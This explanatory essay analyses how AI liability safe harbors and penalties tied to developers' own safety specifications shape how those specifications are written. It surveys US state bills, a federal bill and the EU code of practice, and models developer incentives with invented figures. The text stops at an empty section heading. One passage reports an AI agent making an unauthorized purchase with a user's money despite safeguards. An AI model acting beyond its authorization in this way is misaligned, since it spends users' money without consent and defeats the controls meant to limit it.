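# How compliance-based safe harbors shape the way AI developers write safety specifications

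## Safe harbors and self-declared safety specifications

A safe harbor is a legal rule that removes or reduces liability for anyone who meets stated conditions. Some laws and bills on artificial intelligence protect a developer from certain lawsuits if it publishes an account of how its model should behave or how it manages the model's risks. Other laws fine a developer that breaks the account it published. In both cases, the developer's legal position depends on a text it wrote itself. This could reward weak texts, but it could also lead developers to choose their words carefully, since a court may read them. Most of the evidence comes from older fields, such as medical devices and privacy policies, because the AI laws are new.

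### What a safe harbor is and why legislatures grant one

The phrase "safe harbor" comes from shipping. American court opinions used it only for literal refuges from open water until the 1950s, and then it became a metaphor for conduct that carries no legal consequences (Davies, 2020, *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*). The University of Texas law school article *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, a government database that more than a million American employers use each year to check whether a new hire may work in the country. An employer that ran the check faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible.

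A safe harbor declares that particular facts comply with the law and leaves the legal treatment of all other facts unchanged, according to *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025). Even so, people change their behavior to qualify. In 2004, the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special-education students made up no more than 8.5% of the student body. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, according to Texas Law. The share ended within 0.1 percentage points of the threshold, but one state's trend, with no comparison group, cannot prove that the threshold caused the fall.

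Safe harbors differ in how strongly they protect a company. Immunity ends the lawsuit, while a presumption only makes the court assume a fact, such as reasonable care, until the other side disproves it. Colorado's AI Act offered a presumption, and AEI objected in *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes* that a company would get nothing stronger even if it met all the Act's onerous requirements. *Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (Cauble, 2014) treats both immunity and presumptions as hybrids of rules and standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance (drive no faster than 60), while a standard leaves it to a judge (drive reasonably). A safe harbor adds one fixed answer to a standard that otherwise stays open.

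One reason for a legislature to give up liability is legal certainty. Negligence depends on whether a developer took reasonable care, and nobody has settled what that means for an AI model. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts the lack of clear development standards among the main barriers to deciding such cases. Senator Cynthia Lummis said that her bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), would create "predictable standards" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

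Another reason to offer safe harbors is to encourage disclosure. Developers know far more about their models than customers or courts do, and a company that fears lawsuits is reluctant to publish its models' faults. Immunity removes some of that fear, which is why Haykel calls it a "carrot" for openness and outside audits. Legislators may also hope to increase investment in safety, because a firm has a better reason to pay for precautions if it knows in advance which ones will count toward immunity.

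The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, collected public comments on AI accountability. Few commenters addressed safe harbors, and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have one for harms their systems cause (NTIA, *Liability Rules and Standards*, 2024). Haykel questions whether it is wise to shield developers while the science of making AI reliable is still immature.

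Safe harbors also don't provide complete certainty, because courts reshape them over time. Davies follows one that Congress wrote in 1959 for garment-industry unions, which allowed them some agreements and boycotts that the law forbade to most other unions. A federal appeals court later judged plainly worded contract clauses by their text alone, but when a clause was ambiguous, it looked at outside evidence of how the parties intended to apply it. Under that approach, a court could examine what a company meant if the company relied on ambiguous wording for protection.

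### The documents

A self-declared specification is a document in which a developer states how its product should behave or how it will manage the product's risks. AI developers publish several kinds. A safety framework is a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from the developer's most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon. A model specification states how the developer wants a model to behave and includes the instructions that shape that behavior. Under the RISE Act, it would include even the hidden text that a model receives before a user's first question.

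A model card is a public summary of a model's training, testing, intended uses and limits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of a California bill, that model cards vary so widely in depth that they can make some models falsely appear safer than others.

The shortest self-declared safety specification may be a single line stating a product's intended use. This is the purpose the manufacturer declares for the product, and it often determines which rules apply. The software company Salesforce, for example, told NTIA that its products are general, customizable tools with a low-risk intended purpose, and argued that the customer is responsible for deciding how to use them.

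Conformance means doing what one's specification says, whether or not the specification is demanding. A developer can directly control whether it runs a test it said it would run, but a model's behavior is harder to guarantee. OpenAI had built safeguards to stop its Operator agent from making purchases without permission, but Haykel recounts that in February 2025 Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without authorization. Developers therefore have an innocent reason to write that a model "aims to" do something.

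### Three legal effects

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells an AI assistant that helps doctors write prescriptions. Its published specification states that the assistant flags any dose above the drug maker's maximum and that Larkfield tests every new version on 1,000 past cases before release.

A safe harbor protects a developer that conforms to its specification. Suppose a doctor relies on the assistant and gives a child a dose below the maximum but still too high for a child. Because the assistant flagged everything the specification covered and Larkfield ran its 1,000 cases, the family's suit against Larkfield fails, although the family may still be able to sue the doctor. If the specification had covered children's doses, the same error would have violated it, and Larkfield might have lost its protection.

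A different kind of law penalizes developers for departing from their own safety documents. Larkfield, in a hurry, tests a new version on 200 cases instead of the 1,000 it promised, then releases it. No patient is harmed, but the state fines Larkfield for breaking its own document. California's SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a penalty of this type. It is not a safe harbor, because even a developer that keeps every promise gets no protection from an injured person's lawsuit. But it creates a related incentive to promise less, since Larkfield would not have broken its document by testing 200 cases if it had never promised 1,000.

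The document can also serve as evidence without a special statute. In a negligence suit, a patient's lawyer might show the jury the sentence about 1,000 cases beside a log that records 200. In another trial, Larkfield might present the same sentence with a complete log to show that it took care. NTIA expected disclosures to help injured people decide whether they have a case and to help developers learn which processes they could defend. Haykel suggests that legislatures consider going further by having courts presume a developer liable, unless it proves otherwise, when its AI agent hurts someone because the agent strayed from the industry's best practices or from peer-reviewed reliability methods.

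A safe harbor encourages developers to write a safety specification that qualifies for protection and is easy to satisfy. A penalty for departing from the specification encourages them to make few firm promises. When the specification serves only as evidence, the incentives are mixed, because an ambitious one helps show that the developer took care but also gives the other side a standard to judge the developer against. A developer often cannot draft for only one of these effects, because a framework it publishes to satisfy a regulator may later be used as evidence in a private lawsuit.

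### Who writes the standard

Legal protection can also depend on a text that somebody else wrote. A government agency set the Texas figure of 8.5%, so school districts could fit it only by changing their conduct. A company that writes its own specification can change either its conduct or the specification, so findings about ordinary safe harbors apply only in part.

A single company cannot set an industry body's standards alone, though it may have a seat on the committee that writes them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a group of state bills, modeled on a Texas law, that would protect developers from product-liability suits if they implement external standards. Standards written by outsiders are not necessarily rigorous, however. Under one California proposal, private organizations would certify developers, and the certificate would help them in court.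 Haykel points out that certifiers who need developers as clients may compete by being lax.

A legislature can also let developers write their own specifications but add a content floor, a minimum set by someone else that a specification must contain to earn legal protection. A specification that says "we test as we see fit" may meet the floor if the law requires only that the document address testing, but not if the law requires a stated test, a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. A floor tied to common industry practice is only as stable as that practice, and Haykel finds that AI companies' disclosure methods are still changing considerably.

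### Narrow, vague and strategic wording

The suspected damage takes three forms, which are easiest to see by comparison with a commitment that has none of them, such as this invented one: "Before releasing any model, we test whether it can guide a novice through making a listed pathogen, and we withhold the model if it succeeds in more than 5% of trials."

A narrow specification covers few risks or uses. The same sentence becomes narrow if it applies only to "models offered to the general public through our website", which leaves out models that the company sells to businesses or uses internally. Narrow text can still be precise. Its gaps lie in what it omits, so a reader has to compare the document with what the product does and who uses it to find them.

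A specification is vague if nobody could show that the developer had broken it. For example, "We carry out appropriate testing for serious risks and take proportionate measures" covers every model and every risk, and only a developer that did nothing would clearly violate it. A fair test of vagueness is whether two informed readers can agree on what record or event would prove a breach.

Strategic drafting means wording a specification for its legal effect rather than its effect on safety. It often produces narrow or vague text, but it can also produce the opposite, such as forty pages of warnings written mainly so that the company can later say it warned everyone. The closest parallel in the comments NTIA received is "liability-washing", a term that The Future Society, a nonprofit, used for companies commissioning outside audits to evade liability.

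A specification's wording alone rarely proves that the developer chose it strategically. A developer may write vaguely because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk, or narrowly because its product does little. Better evidence would be internal drafts that record the reason for an edit, or a change with suspicious timing, such as "we will" becoming "we may" in the month before a penalty takes effect while the company's testing stays the same.

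### The rival hypothesis

There are good reasons to think that legal weight improves safety specifications. A promise with no legal force is easy to make and break. If breaking it could lead to a fine or the loss of a legal defense, someone inside the company has to check that the engineers can keep it, and later that they did. Lawyers may remove some sentences that sound good, but the public benefits more from a shorter specification that the company follows than from a longer one it ignores.

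An older version of this argument appears in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, where Braithwaite (1982) proposed that companies write their own rules and the state enforce them. Braithwaite pointed to partial examples in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals, examined the model's weaknesses, and concluded that it could play an important part in a mix of regulatory strategies. For AI, Bloomstone favors safe harbors for companies that commit to reporting, disclosure and monitoring, arguing that this would hold developers to their stated principles and avoid box-ticking rules. Haykel, though wary of immunity, adds that openness lets developers compare themselves with competitors and could help courts work out what reasonable care requires.

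These arguments and the case for distortion are both about incentives, and they share some predictions. Under either, companies would rewrite their documents once the law gives them force. Both are also consistent with high conformance, since a company can keep all its promises either by trying harder or by promising less. Telling them apart requires measuring how demanding the text is, and preferably what the company does, before and after the law changes.

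Most kinds of evidence on this question are incomplete. Economic models show the direction of an incentive under stated assumptions, but not how strongly real companies respond to it. Court decisions show how judges treat standards and company documents. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions for this purpose, but disputes that settle early usually leave no decision to survey. Medical devices offer natural experiments, in which a legal change affects some products and researchers can compare them with the rest. Privacy policies are numerous enough for researchers to analyze their wording statistically. Product standards and online platforms have long, detailed histories, but usually no comparison group. Studies of frontier AI safety frameworks examine the documents at issue, but only a few companies publish them,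 and the laws that give them force have had little time to produce results.

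## AI laws and bills that give legal effect to a developer's own documents

As of December 2026, California can fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. Two bills, one in Congress and one in Illinois, would instead give developers immunity based on their own documents, but neither has become law. Their terms show how much protection legislators have considered offering and how little the documents would have had to contain.

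### The federal RISE Act

The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers or engineers, use them to serve clients. The client could sue only the professional. People who use the same product on their own would keep any right to sue the developer.

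The congressional bill defines "error" broadly. It includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm, and any failure to do something the product represents itself as able to do. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and people could still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The specification includes the hidden prompt, any guiding document that the developer used in training, and the instructions for human raters whose feedback shapes the model. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

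These terms leave less room for strategic drafting in the specification than in the model card. Much of the specification consists of the instructions the product runs on, so Larkfield, the invented company with the prescribing assistant, could publish gentler instructions only by running its product on them. The model card is only a description. It must be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as the cards of "industry peers", so a thin card could qualify if every competitor's card were thin. The same clause could also improve quality, since a developer that improved its card would raise the minimum for everyone else. The bill does not define which companies count as peers, and no agency would review the documents, so a court would probably settle the question only after someone had sued.

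Immunity would not depend on whether the product followed its specification. If Larkfield's published instructions required the assistant to flag every dose above the maximum and the assistant missed one, the miss would count as an "error", and Larkfield would still be immune unless it had been reckless or worse. Larkfield would therefore have little reason to weaken an ambitious specification for fear of breaking it, but also less reason to make sure that the assistant met it.

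The duty to update is stricter, though it has gaps. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. If Larkfield learned on March 1 that its assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms and published nothing, a patient who suffered an overdose on April 10 because the doctor had no warning could sue, but a patient who suffered the same overdose on March 20 probably could not. Because the 30 days start when the developer discovers the fault, a company that looks for fewer faults would have fewer to disclose, although a court might eventually call that reckless.

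Senator Cynthia Lummis's office denied that the bill creates blanket immunity, saying that developers must disclose their specifications and professionals remain responsible for their advice. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, but Congress did not vote to enact it before its intended start date of December 1, 2025.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than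 $100 million in computing.

A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published and adhered to a "safety and security protocol" before releasing the model, and published a report at release that summarized its risk assessments.

The protocol needs a high-level summary under seven headings:

- testing
- risk thresholds
- mitigations
- use of outside assessors
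- cybersecurity
- monitoring after release
- deciding when a model needs new assessments

A developer can satisfy the required headings while committing to little. It must include an "illustrative summary of the potential actions" it may take when a model reaches a threshold. If it wrote that its response "may include further internal review", it would adhere to its protocol whether or not it reviewed anything. It must also state "whether and how" it uses outside assessors, so truthfully stating that it uses none would be enough. The developer could also redact proprietary information without publishing a reason.

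The bill doesn't assign anyone to review the protocol, and it requires the developer to adhere to it only "prior to the release". A developer must describe how it will monitor a model after release, but the bill doesn't make immunity conditional on carrying out that monitoring. A company that abandoned its monitoring might still lose protection if a court found this reckless. A separate exception removes both publication requirements when the developer reasonably foresees no material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated. The developer makes that judgment first.

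A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by signing an agreement that lets a US federal agency test its models. In a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI had raised the same idea of letting such frameworks count toward state requirements.

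OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in spring 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team argued that a patchwork of state rules would create friction without improving safety much, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement to Munis (*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026).

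Two law professors told Munis that the exchange was lopsided. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that holding companies liable for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually require proof of intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills that would increase developers' liability, said the bill offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. PPC Land reports that even the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would contain sweeping liability relief.

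In May, OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, excerpted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer said, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been silent on the liability provision. This silence is odd, since the shield was the bill's central provision and, according to Transformer, the sponsor had described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. The episode is evidence about lobbying but doesn't show how OpenAI would have written a protocol under the bill.

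The Illinois General Assembly's official record for *SB3444* (2026) lists no action after May 22, 2026, when the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee. Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. That law requires outside audits from 2028.

### Defenses in Texas and Colorado

Texas law already provides a defense that relies mainly on a third-party standard. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits a short list of AI uses. Most of its prohibitions on companies depend on intent, such as the ban on developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can sue under the statute, though licensing agencies can impose follow-up sanctions.

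The Texas defense protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal-review route also requires the company to comply substantially with a recognized framework, such as the generative AI risk-management profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Following the profile is therefore not a complete defense, and a company that found the violation by having its staff attack the system (red-teaming) would not need to follow any framework.

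The Texas law provides limited evidence of how safe harbors shape specifications. A developer that wants the internal-review defense must show "substantial" compliance, and its own records would presumably be the main evidence, so their wording matters somewhat. But the law already presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice avoids a suit. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. These sums alone wouldn't justify much effort over wording for a large developer.

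Colorado abandoned the approach when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the presumption of reasonable care, which AEI had thought too weak. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law regulates automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, complying with the new law is not a defense to a violation of any other law.

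The developer's words still carry considerable legal weight in Colorado because they help define what the product is for. When a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, its developer is liable only if the customer used it in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Suppose a company sells software for sorting customer emails, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. If the ranking is discriminatory, the employer may be liable but not the developer.

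This gives the developer a reason to declare a narrow intended use, but the declaration works only if its marketing, contracts and product settings are equally narrow. Any one of the six verbs is enough to make the developer responsible for a use. If a salesperson had pitched the email software to the employer's hiring department, a manual that mentioned only emails would not protect the developer.

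Similarly, a general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law entirely if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these important decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output for them.

Colorado's law also rewards fuller documentation. A developer must tell its business customers about intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and the categories of training data. The law generally voids contracts that make one party pay for the other's share of discrimination damages. A developer that supplied the required documents may still rely on such a contract for uses it never intended or promoted, so it benefits from documenting the product's limits thoroughly and defining its purpose narrowly.

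### Penalties in California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which include a model escaping its developer's control.

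The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using outside standards and best practices
- setting risk thresholds
- applying mitigations
- reviewing those mitigations before deployment
- using third-party assessors
- updating the framework
- securing model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works
- responding to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

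This list requires the document to cover certain subjects but sets almost no minimum for how strict it must be. A developer must explain how it sets thresholds, but the law doesn't specify what they should be. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and still comply by doing everything in its document.

A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

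That exception applies to statements, not to the duty to comply. Suppose a developer writes in its framework, "We will complete biological testing before every release." If it later reports in good faith that it completed the tests, and the report proves wrong despite reasonable checks, the exception protects the report. If it runs out of time and releases the model before finishing the tests, it has broken its framework, and good faith is no defense, though it might reduce the penalty. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer "We aim to complete biological testing before release," and nothing in the ten headings clearly prevents that wording.

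The law requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore remove a promise, but it must do so publicly and give a reason, which the law doesn't require anyone to approve. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

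Outsiders can also compare the promises with summaries that a large developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model. These cover the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results and the involvement of third parties. The developer writes the summaries too, but the ban on misleading statements applies to them. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature dropped the annual third-party audits that had been part of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

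The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. The fine alone is a modest incentive for a developer to weaken its framework, but a developer might still do so to avoid the publicity of a state lawsuit, or because an injured person could use a broken promise as evidence.

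In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) than the one that became law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the earlier version prohibited developers from deploying frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to Davis Polk. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

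Large developers in New York will have to publish and follow a framework much like California's, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may matter more for drafting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the law gives this office the power to make rules. If the office used that power to specify what a framework must contain, developers would have less freedom to satisfy the law with general language.

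Developers are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to check whether they can reuse their existing frameworks and documentation. If a lawyer softens a sentence to reduce the risk in one state, the stronger wording may therefore be lost from the framework used in every state.

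### Federal proposals without a shield

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a private draft of a federal law that would penalize weak documents without protecting anyone from lawsuits. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI later hired Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, as head of strategic futures. The draft shows what a federal law might look like, not what Congress has agreed to consider.

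Ball's draft would require a model specification from any developer that makes language models for children, or that has at least 25 million monthly users and a product minors might foreseeably use. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish safety frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission could punish failure to publish an adequate document as an unfair or deceptive practice.

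The draft sets much higher minimum requirements for content than those in Illinois and California. A safety framework would have to state the actions that the developer "will take" when a model reaches a threshold, whereas SB 3444 calls for examples of actions it "may take". The framework would also need criteria for stopping training or deployment. A model specification would have to list its inviolable rules and explain which instructions take priority in a conflict. The developer would have to keep every earlier version public, with a log explaining the changes, so readers could see when a "must" was changed to "should". However, the draft does not separately require developers to follow their frameworks, so a developer that published a demanding framework and ignored it would face a less certain penalty than in California.

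The draft contains no safe harbor from lawsuits either. Courts would continue to apply ordinary liability law, and they would have to consider how the developer distributed its model and who controlled it when the harm occurred. For three years, the draft would preempt new state obligations on developers in several areas, including mandatory disclosure of safety assessments, which could displace at least part of SB 53.

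Preemption without immunity would change developers' incentives differently from the RISE Act. If Congress displaced state penalties without replacing them, developers would have less reason to dilute their frameworks, but also less legal reason to follow them. PPC Land reports that the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws. Transformer later reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating a package that would combine some preemption with protections for children and against deepfakes.

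### The European code of practice

Independent experts drafted the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was complete by July 10, 2025, and covers transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs the safety chapter must write its own safety framework along the lines the code sets out and submit it to the European Commission's AI Office.

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act let developers that sign the code of practice rely on it to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards replace it. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. The Act reserves a full presumption of conformity for companies that follow the formal standards, so signing the code makes compliance easier to prove but doesn't guarantee that the Commission will agree.

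The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when setting the fine. Fines of this size give a large company far more reason to care about its documents than California's $1 million fine does. But a developer gains less from vague wording when the regulator can compare its framework with a detailed code and ask for more.

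These provisions do not protect a signatory from private lawsuits. In Illinois, SB 3444 would have let a developer with a suitable protocol gain immunity from suits over critical harms by agreeing to the European requirements.

### The terms compared

| Law or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Who writes the text | Who checks it | What meeting the terms earns | What falling short costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
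| RISE Act | Federal bill, not enacted | Developer | Courts, once someone sues | Immunity for errors in professional use | Lost immunity; for late updates, only if they cause harm |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled in committee | Developer | No named reviewer | Immunity for critical harms | Lost immunity, if the departure came before release |
| Texas AI statute | In force | NIST or another outside body; developer keeps records | Attorney general and courts | A defense for violations found by internal review | Loss of that defense |
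| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due in force January 1, 2027 | Developer | Attorney general; courts in discrimination suits | No liability for discrimination from uses it neither intended nor promoted | State penalties for missing disclosures |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer, under ten headings | Attorney general | No immunity | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force January 1, 2027 | Developer | New state office and attorney general | No immunity | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
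| Ball's draft | Private draft | Developer, with detailed minimum contents | Federal Trade Commission | No immunity | Federal penalties for inadequate documents |
| EU code of practice | In use | Outside experts write the code; developer writes its framework | European Commission | An easier way to show compliance with the AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act |

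## What economic theory predicts about how specifications are written

Economists usually assume that a company buys safeguards until another dollar spent on them would save it less than a dollar in liability. A safe harbor based on a self-declared specification gives the company a second way to save money, because the company chooses the wording that determines whether it is liable.

### A worked example

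Suppose Larkfield, the invented maker of the prescribing assistant, can publish one of three specifications. In the strict one, it promises to flag any dose too high for the patient's age and weight, and to test each version on 1,000 cases. In the lax but precise one, it promises only to flag doses above the adult maximum and to test 50 cases. In the vague one, it promises "appropriate measures to identify unsafe doses". Larkfield builds only the safeguards that its specification requires.

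All the figures below are invented. Expected liability is what Larkfield would pay injured patients, on average, if it had no legal protection.

| Specification | Safeguards ($ million) | Expected liability ($ million) | Chance of breach | Total without safe harbor ($ million) | Total with safe harbor ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 60 | 30% | 80 | 38 |
| Lax but precise | 5 | 100 | 5% | 105 | 10 |
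| Vague | 5 | 100 | 2% | 105 | 7 |

Without a safe harbor, the strict specification is cheapest, because an extra $15 million of safeguards saves $40 million in liability. With one, Larkfield pays only if a court finds that it broke its own specification. The strict specification then costs $20 million plus 30% of $60 million, or $38 million, while the vague one costs $5 million plus 2% of $100 million, or $7 million. Switching from strict to vague therefore saves Larkfield $31 million. If liability equals the harm done, the switch also raises uncompensated harm from $42 million to $98 million.

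Now suppose a reviewer denies protection to weak specifications with probability p. A denial exposes Larkfield to the $98 million it would otherwise avoid, so the expected cost of the vague text is 7 + 98p million dollars. This equals the strict text's $38 million when p is about 0.32. The lax but precise text reaches $38 million when p is about 0.29. A reviewer who caught one weak specification in three, and never rejected a strict one, would therefore make the strict text the cheapest again.

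The result depends mainly on the assumption that weak and strict specifications earn the same protection, and less on the chances of breach. If Larkfield kept its protection after any breach, as a developer would under the RISE Act, the strict text would cost $20 million and the others $5 million, so a weak text would still be cheaper. The strict text's chance of breach adds $18 million to its cost and raises the necessary rate of denial from 0.15 to 0.32.

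Weaker protection, such as the presumption of reasonable care that Colorado dropped, gives developers less reason to write weak specifications. If such a presumption defeated fewer than about 45% of the claims against a conforming developer, the strict specification would still be the cheapest.

The example also assumes that Larkfield's safeguards match its text. If Larkfield could combine vague wording with strict safeguards, it would pay $21.2 million under the safe harbor. That is still more than the $7 million it would pay with vague wording and weak safeguards, so it would weaken both. Under a penalty like California's, the developer remains fully liable for harm and still has reason to buy the strict safeguards. With a $1 million fine for a breach, vague wording would save Larkfield $280,000 on average, so it might make its text vaguer without changing its safeguards.

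The example also gives some support to the rival hypothesis that legal weight improves conduct. Suppose Larkfield could spend $5 million on compliance staff and cut the strict text's chance of breach from 30% to 10%. Under the safe harbor, this would reduce its total cost from $38 million to $31 million. Legal protection does encourage a developer to keep strict promises, but in this example it doesn't encourage Larkfield to choose the strict text in the first place.

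### Combining liability with regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know their models better than any agency does, which favors liability, because a company that pays for harm has reason to use what it knows to prevent it. A safe harbor for self-declared specifications also relies on the developer's knowledge, but the developer may use that knowledge to write specifications it cannot breach.

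Regulation has an advantage over liability when the potential harm far exceeds what the injurer can pay. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster that would cause $200 billion of harm. Safeguards costing $10 million would leave a 1% chance of disaster, $50 million would leave 0.5%, and $200 million would leave 0.1%. Counting all the harm, the most expensive safeguards are the best, with a total expected cost of $400 million against $2.01 billion for the cheapest. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion. If it had to pay regardless of fault, its own expected costs would be $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it would choose the cheapest safeguards.

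Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives than liability without fault, because a careful developer may pay nothing. On these figures, however, even a developer certain to win in court would save at most $50 million. That would justify the middle option, which costs an extra $40 million, but not the safest, which costs an extra $190 million.

The same ceiling applies to a voluntary safe harbor, because a developer won't spend more to qualify for immunity than the immunity is worth to it. A legislature that wanted the $200 million safeguards would therefore probably have to require them. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may avoid suit or be unable to pay.

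Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favor combining them in some circumstances, but for another reason: companies may not know how much care a court will demand. In their model, a company that takes precaution x expects to pay

C(x) + R(x) × A(x)

where C is the cost of precaution, A is the expected cost of accidents, and R is the probability that a court will find the precaution inadequate. Taking more precaution reduces both A and R.

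For example, suppose expected accident costs are $50 million and the company has a 40% chance of being liable. Spending another $1 million on precaution would prevent $1 million in accidents, so society would break even. The company's share of that saving is $400,000. If the extra precaution also lowers its chance of being held liable by two percentage points, it saves another $1 million and has reason to spend more than is best for society. If courts are so unpredictable that the chance falls by only half a point, the second saving is $250,000, and the company will spend too little. Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as a technology for which the legal standard is very uncertain, and the same is probably true of AI today.

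When uncertainty makes companies too careless, a regulator helps by setting a minimum standard. Kolstad and colleagues show that the best minimum is usually below the level of care society wants, because fear of liability leads companies to take additional care. That fear persists only if a company that meets the minimum can still lose a lawsuit. With complete immunity, a company that met the minimum would face no liability and have no legal reason to exceed it. A legislature that set a modest minimum for what specifications must contain, and granted full immunity for meeting it, would therefore lose the additional care that justified setting the minimum low.

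### When full immunity could be efficient

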